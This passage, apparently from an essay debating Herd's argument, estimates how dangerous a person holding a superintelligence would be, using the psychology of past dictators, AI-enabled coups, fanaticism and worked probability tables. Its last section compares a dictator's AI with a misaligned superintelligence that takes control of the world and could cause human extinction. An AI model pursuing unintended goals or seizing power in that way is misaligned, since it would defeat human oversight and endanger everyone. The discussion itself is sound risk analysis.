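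Herd says that he is very uncertain and has found almost no other close analysis of the question. His historical evidence is also thin. One of his main examples is Russian serfdom, and he says that everything he knows about the period came from asking two AI models. A reader also objected that someone who hurts people whenever it brings him a small profit is already bad, even if he would stop when the profit disappeared. This fairly describes callousness, but Herd's prediction requires only that the harm would stop.

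His expectation about honest advice is harder to defend. He thinks a man strong enough to seize power would be unlikely to make his AI flatter him. Mao and Stalin were both strong enough to win absolute power, and both punished or rejected the truth when they disliked it.

A commenter on the debate doubts that comfort leads to moral growth at all, and compares the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and never meets a difficulty. The commenter reads Herd as assuming that the ruler has a small chance each day of asking for the change that leads to a good future. Over centuries he would almost certainly ask. But he might first make some other request that could not be undone, such as an order to alter his own mind. If the yearly chance of the good choice is g and that of the bad one is b, and both are small, the chance that the bad one comes first is about

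b / (b + g)

If g is 2 per cent and b is 1 per cent, this is one in three, no matter how long he lives. A long life helps only if he can correct his early mistakes.

*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* makes a similar case for a living ruler. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what a person would want if he knew more and had thought for longer. Even if that claim is correct, a ruler could give irreversible orders without reflecting first. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a post that takes the opposite view, guesses that about 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy when they are under no pressure.

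### One ruler or many

Herd would prefer that nobody build a superintelligence until people understand the risks better, so a dictator is not his ideal. He defends control by one person mainly because he fears what would happen if millions of people had AI systems that could invent weapons and build still stronger AI. There would have to be a defence against every such weapon, or somebody would have to watch everyone, which would concentrate power again.

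Cousin_it answers that defences would improve too. If someone made a virus in a basement, somebody else's AI could find a cure, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. Whether Herd or Cousin_it is right depends mostly on technology. The personalities of past dictators don't help answer that question, but they are relevant to how dangerous Herd's alternative would be.

Herd thinks a small group in joint control of a superintelligence would be safer than one person, because a single sadist would be less likely to get his way. But Stalin began by sharing power with a small group, so the members would need a way to stop one of them from taking over.

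### Whom would the ruler resemble?

Estimates for past dictators apply to a future ruler only if he comes to power in a similar way. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a handful of people seize power even in an established democracy, because it could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup has always required. The possible plotters they consider include heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

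Stalin is a good comparison if control of the superintelligence goes to the winner of a violent struggle. A party secretary whom colleagues promote may be milder, as Stalin's successors were. But those successors may have been restrained because they had to share power, and a ruler with a superintelligence would not have to.

The best evidence about an elected president comes from expert ratings of American presidents and of election candidates, but neither group held absolute power. Herd guesses that the sitting American president would probably end up in control, and suggests putting a lot of effort into the 2028 election.

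There is even less evidence about the head of an AI company. Estimates of psychopathy among managers vary widely, and none is specific to AI companies. Such a person would have reached that position by raising money and hiring people, without having to kill anyone.

How the ruler gained absolute power may matter more than the position he held before. Suppose 5 per cent of the people who could take control have some dangerous trait. If one of them gains control by accident, the chance that he has the trait is 5 per cent. If he has to seize it, and people with the trait are ten times as likely to try and just as likely to succeed, the chance is (10 × 5)/(10 × 5 + 95), or 34 per cent. A company head who staged a coup might therefore resemble past dictators more than a president who acquired the same power lawfully would.

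AI could also weaken this selection. In the past, a plotter had to risk execution and usually be willing to order killings. If taking over required only an instruction to a machine, more people with ordinary personalities might do it. Herd expects that even scrupulous people would take control if their AI persuaded them that the alternative was far worse.

People would also know something about the particular man. Suppose that 20 per cent of comparable rulers have the trait, and that a long record of treating subordinates decently is half as common among those who have it as among those who do not. A man with such a record then has an 11 per cent chance of having the trait (0.1/0.9). The record does not lower the risk further because people with dark traits can behave well for years, as Pol Pot did when he was a teacher, whose former pupils remembered him as gentle.

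### A worked example

Let q be the share of such rulers who have a dangerous trait, and let a be the chance that a ruler who has it acts on it once he is secure. The risk from the trait is q × a. The table compares two possible values of q with the value for a person drawn at random from a population in which 1 per cent have the trait.

| Share with the trait | 5% of them act on it | 50% act on it | 90% act on it |
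| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (random person) | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 20% (ruler, lower share) | 1% | 10% | 18% |
| 60% (ruler, higher share) | 3% | 30% | 54% |

If half of those with the trait would act on it, the risk is 10 or 30 per cent for a ruler, against 0.5 per cent for a random person. Tripling either the share with the trait or the chance of acting on it triples the risk, so the input we know least about matters most. For rulers, the two shares in the table differ by a factor of three, while the chances of acting on the trait differ by a factor of 18. Researchers could narrow the range of shares by rating a random sample of dictators, but they have no way to observe how a completely secure ruler behaves.

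The chance that a ruler would act on a trait also depends on the trait. It is probably low for Machiavellianism, which is much less useful to a ruler who is already safe, and higher for sadism. But only the more common traits could plausibly be present in 60 per cent of such rulers. If 2 to 30 per cent were sadistic and half of those acted on it, the risk of a ruler acting on sadism would be 1 to 15 per cent.

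That is close to Herd's range of 1 to 10 per cent for a truly horrible outcome, but the agreement means little because both ranges rest on guesses. The one-half figure may also be much too high, because about 2 in 100 ordinary people would reach the cut-off used for sadistic dictators, and most of them would probably not torture a population if they could.

A very long reign would make a ruler more likely to begin acting on the trait at some point. If the chance were 1 per cent each year, it would add up to 51 per cent over 70 years and 99 per cent over 500. If he became kinder with time, as Herd expects, the yearly chance would fall and the total could stay well below these figures.

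The formula also leaves out rulers who do terrible things without having the trait. If 5 per cent of them did so, the total risk would be

qa + 0.05(1 − q)

If *a* is one half, the risk is about 5.5 per cent for a random person and 14 or 32 per cent for a ruler. The ruler would be roughly three to six times as dangerous as a random person, instead of 20 to 60 times. Most of the risk from the random person would come from ordinary failings such as bad judgement or a mistaken cause.

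### Rare sadism, common callousness and fanaticism

Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. Suppose a ruler has a 2 per cent chance of being a sadist who acts on his sadism and a 20 per cent chance of being callous enough to let people suffer whenever they are in his way. The possibility of sadism adds more expected harm than the possibility of callousness if the sadist would do more than ten times as much damage as the callous ruler.

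A sadistic ruler with a superintelligence might easily cause more suffering than any past sadist. The need for guards and prisons, and the deaths of victims, have limited how much suffering sadists could cause. A superintelligence might let him keep victims alive indefinitely or create new minds that could suffer, which a merely callous ruler would have no reason to do.

The harm a sadistic ruler would do depends largely on what he wants. The unproven stories about Hitler watching the hangings and Stalin laughing at Zinoviev's last moments both concern pleasure in the fate of particular enemies. A ruler who wanted only that might be satisfied with a few hundred victims, and a callous ruler who neglected a billion people could do more harm. Sadism is the main danger only if the ruler would want more suffering simply because he could cause it.

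Another objection is that fanaticism is more likely than sadism and could be nearly as destructive. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the worst futures may come from fanatics who control obedient AI, because fanatics may still endorse their values after long reflection. Althaus's *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* notes that a fanatic may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on "wrongdoers", which could mean anyone who does not share his beliefs.

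*David Althaus's Shortform* cites reports that senior Iranian officials ordered the rape of female prisoners to keep them out of heaven. If the reports are right about the motive, neither wealth nor safety would remove the officials' reason for the cruelty. Althaus thinks some fanatics would use AI to make the world fit their beliefs rather than give them up.

Twentieth-century history supports the worry about doctrine better than the worry about sadism. Doctrine contributed to the killing of millions under Hitler, Stalin and Mao, while nobody has proved that any of the three enjoyed other people's pain. Abundance might weaken some doctrines. Stalin took the peasants' grain partly to pay for industry, and a superintelligence would make that unnecessary. It could also show Hitler that there was no Jewish conspiracy, if he were willing to accept the evidence. But abundance would not remove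 his wish for a racially pure empire.

In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one of its writers argues that the values of whoever holds power matter most. He or she contrasts the peace that an overwhelmingly powerful but liberal United States maintained with the genocides of powerful fanatics. The comparison counts against the idea that great power always leads to atrocity. It is less reassuring about a single ruler, because American presidents had to face courts and elections.

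### A dictator's obedient AI or a misaligned one

A misaligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might also take control of the world. Davidson leans towards thinking that this would be less bad than a human takeover, partly because he considers an AI less likely to be sadistic or vengeful. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* adds that such a system would have no practical reason to mistreat people and could keep them alive using very few resources, which resembles Herd's argument about a secure ruler. A reader of Davidson's earlier version objected that almost no competent human wants everyone dead, whereas an AI with unpredictable goals could well cause human extinction. The evidence about dictators bears only on the human side of this comparison. It gives some reason to fear a ruler who is indifferent to suffering, and a weaker reason to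 fear one who wants it. It does not show what goals a misaligned superintelligence would have, or whether extinction would be worse than living under an immortal sadist.
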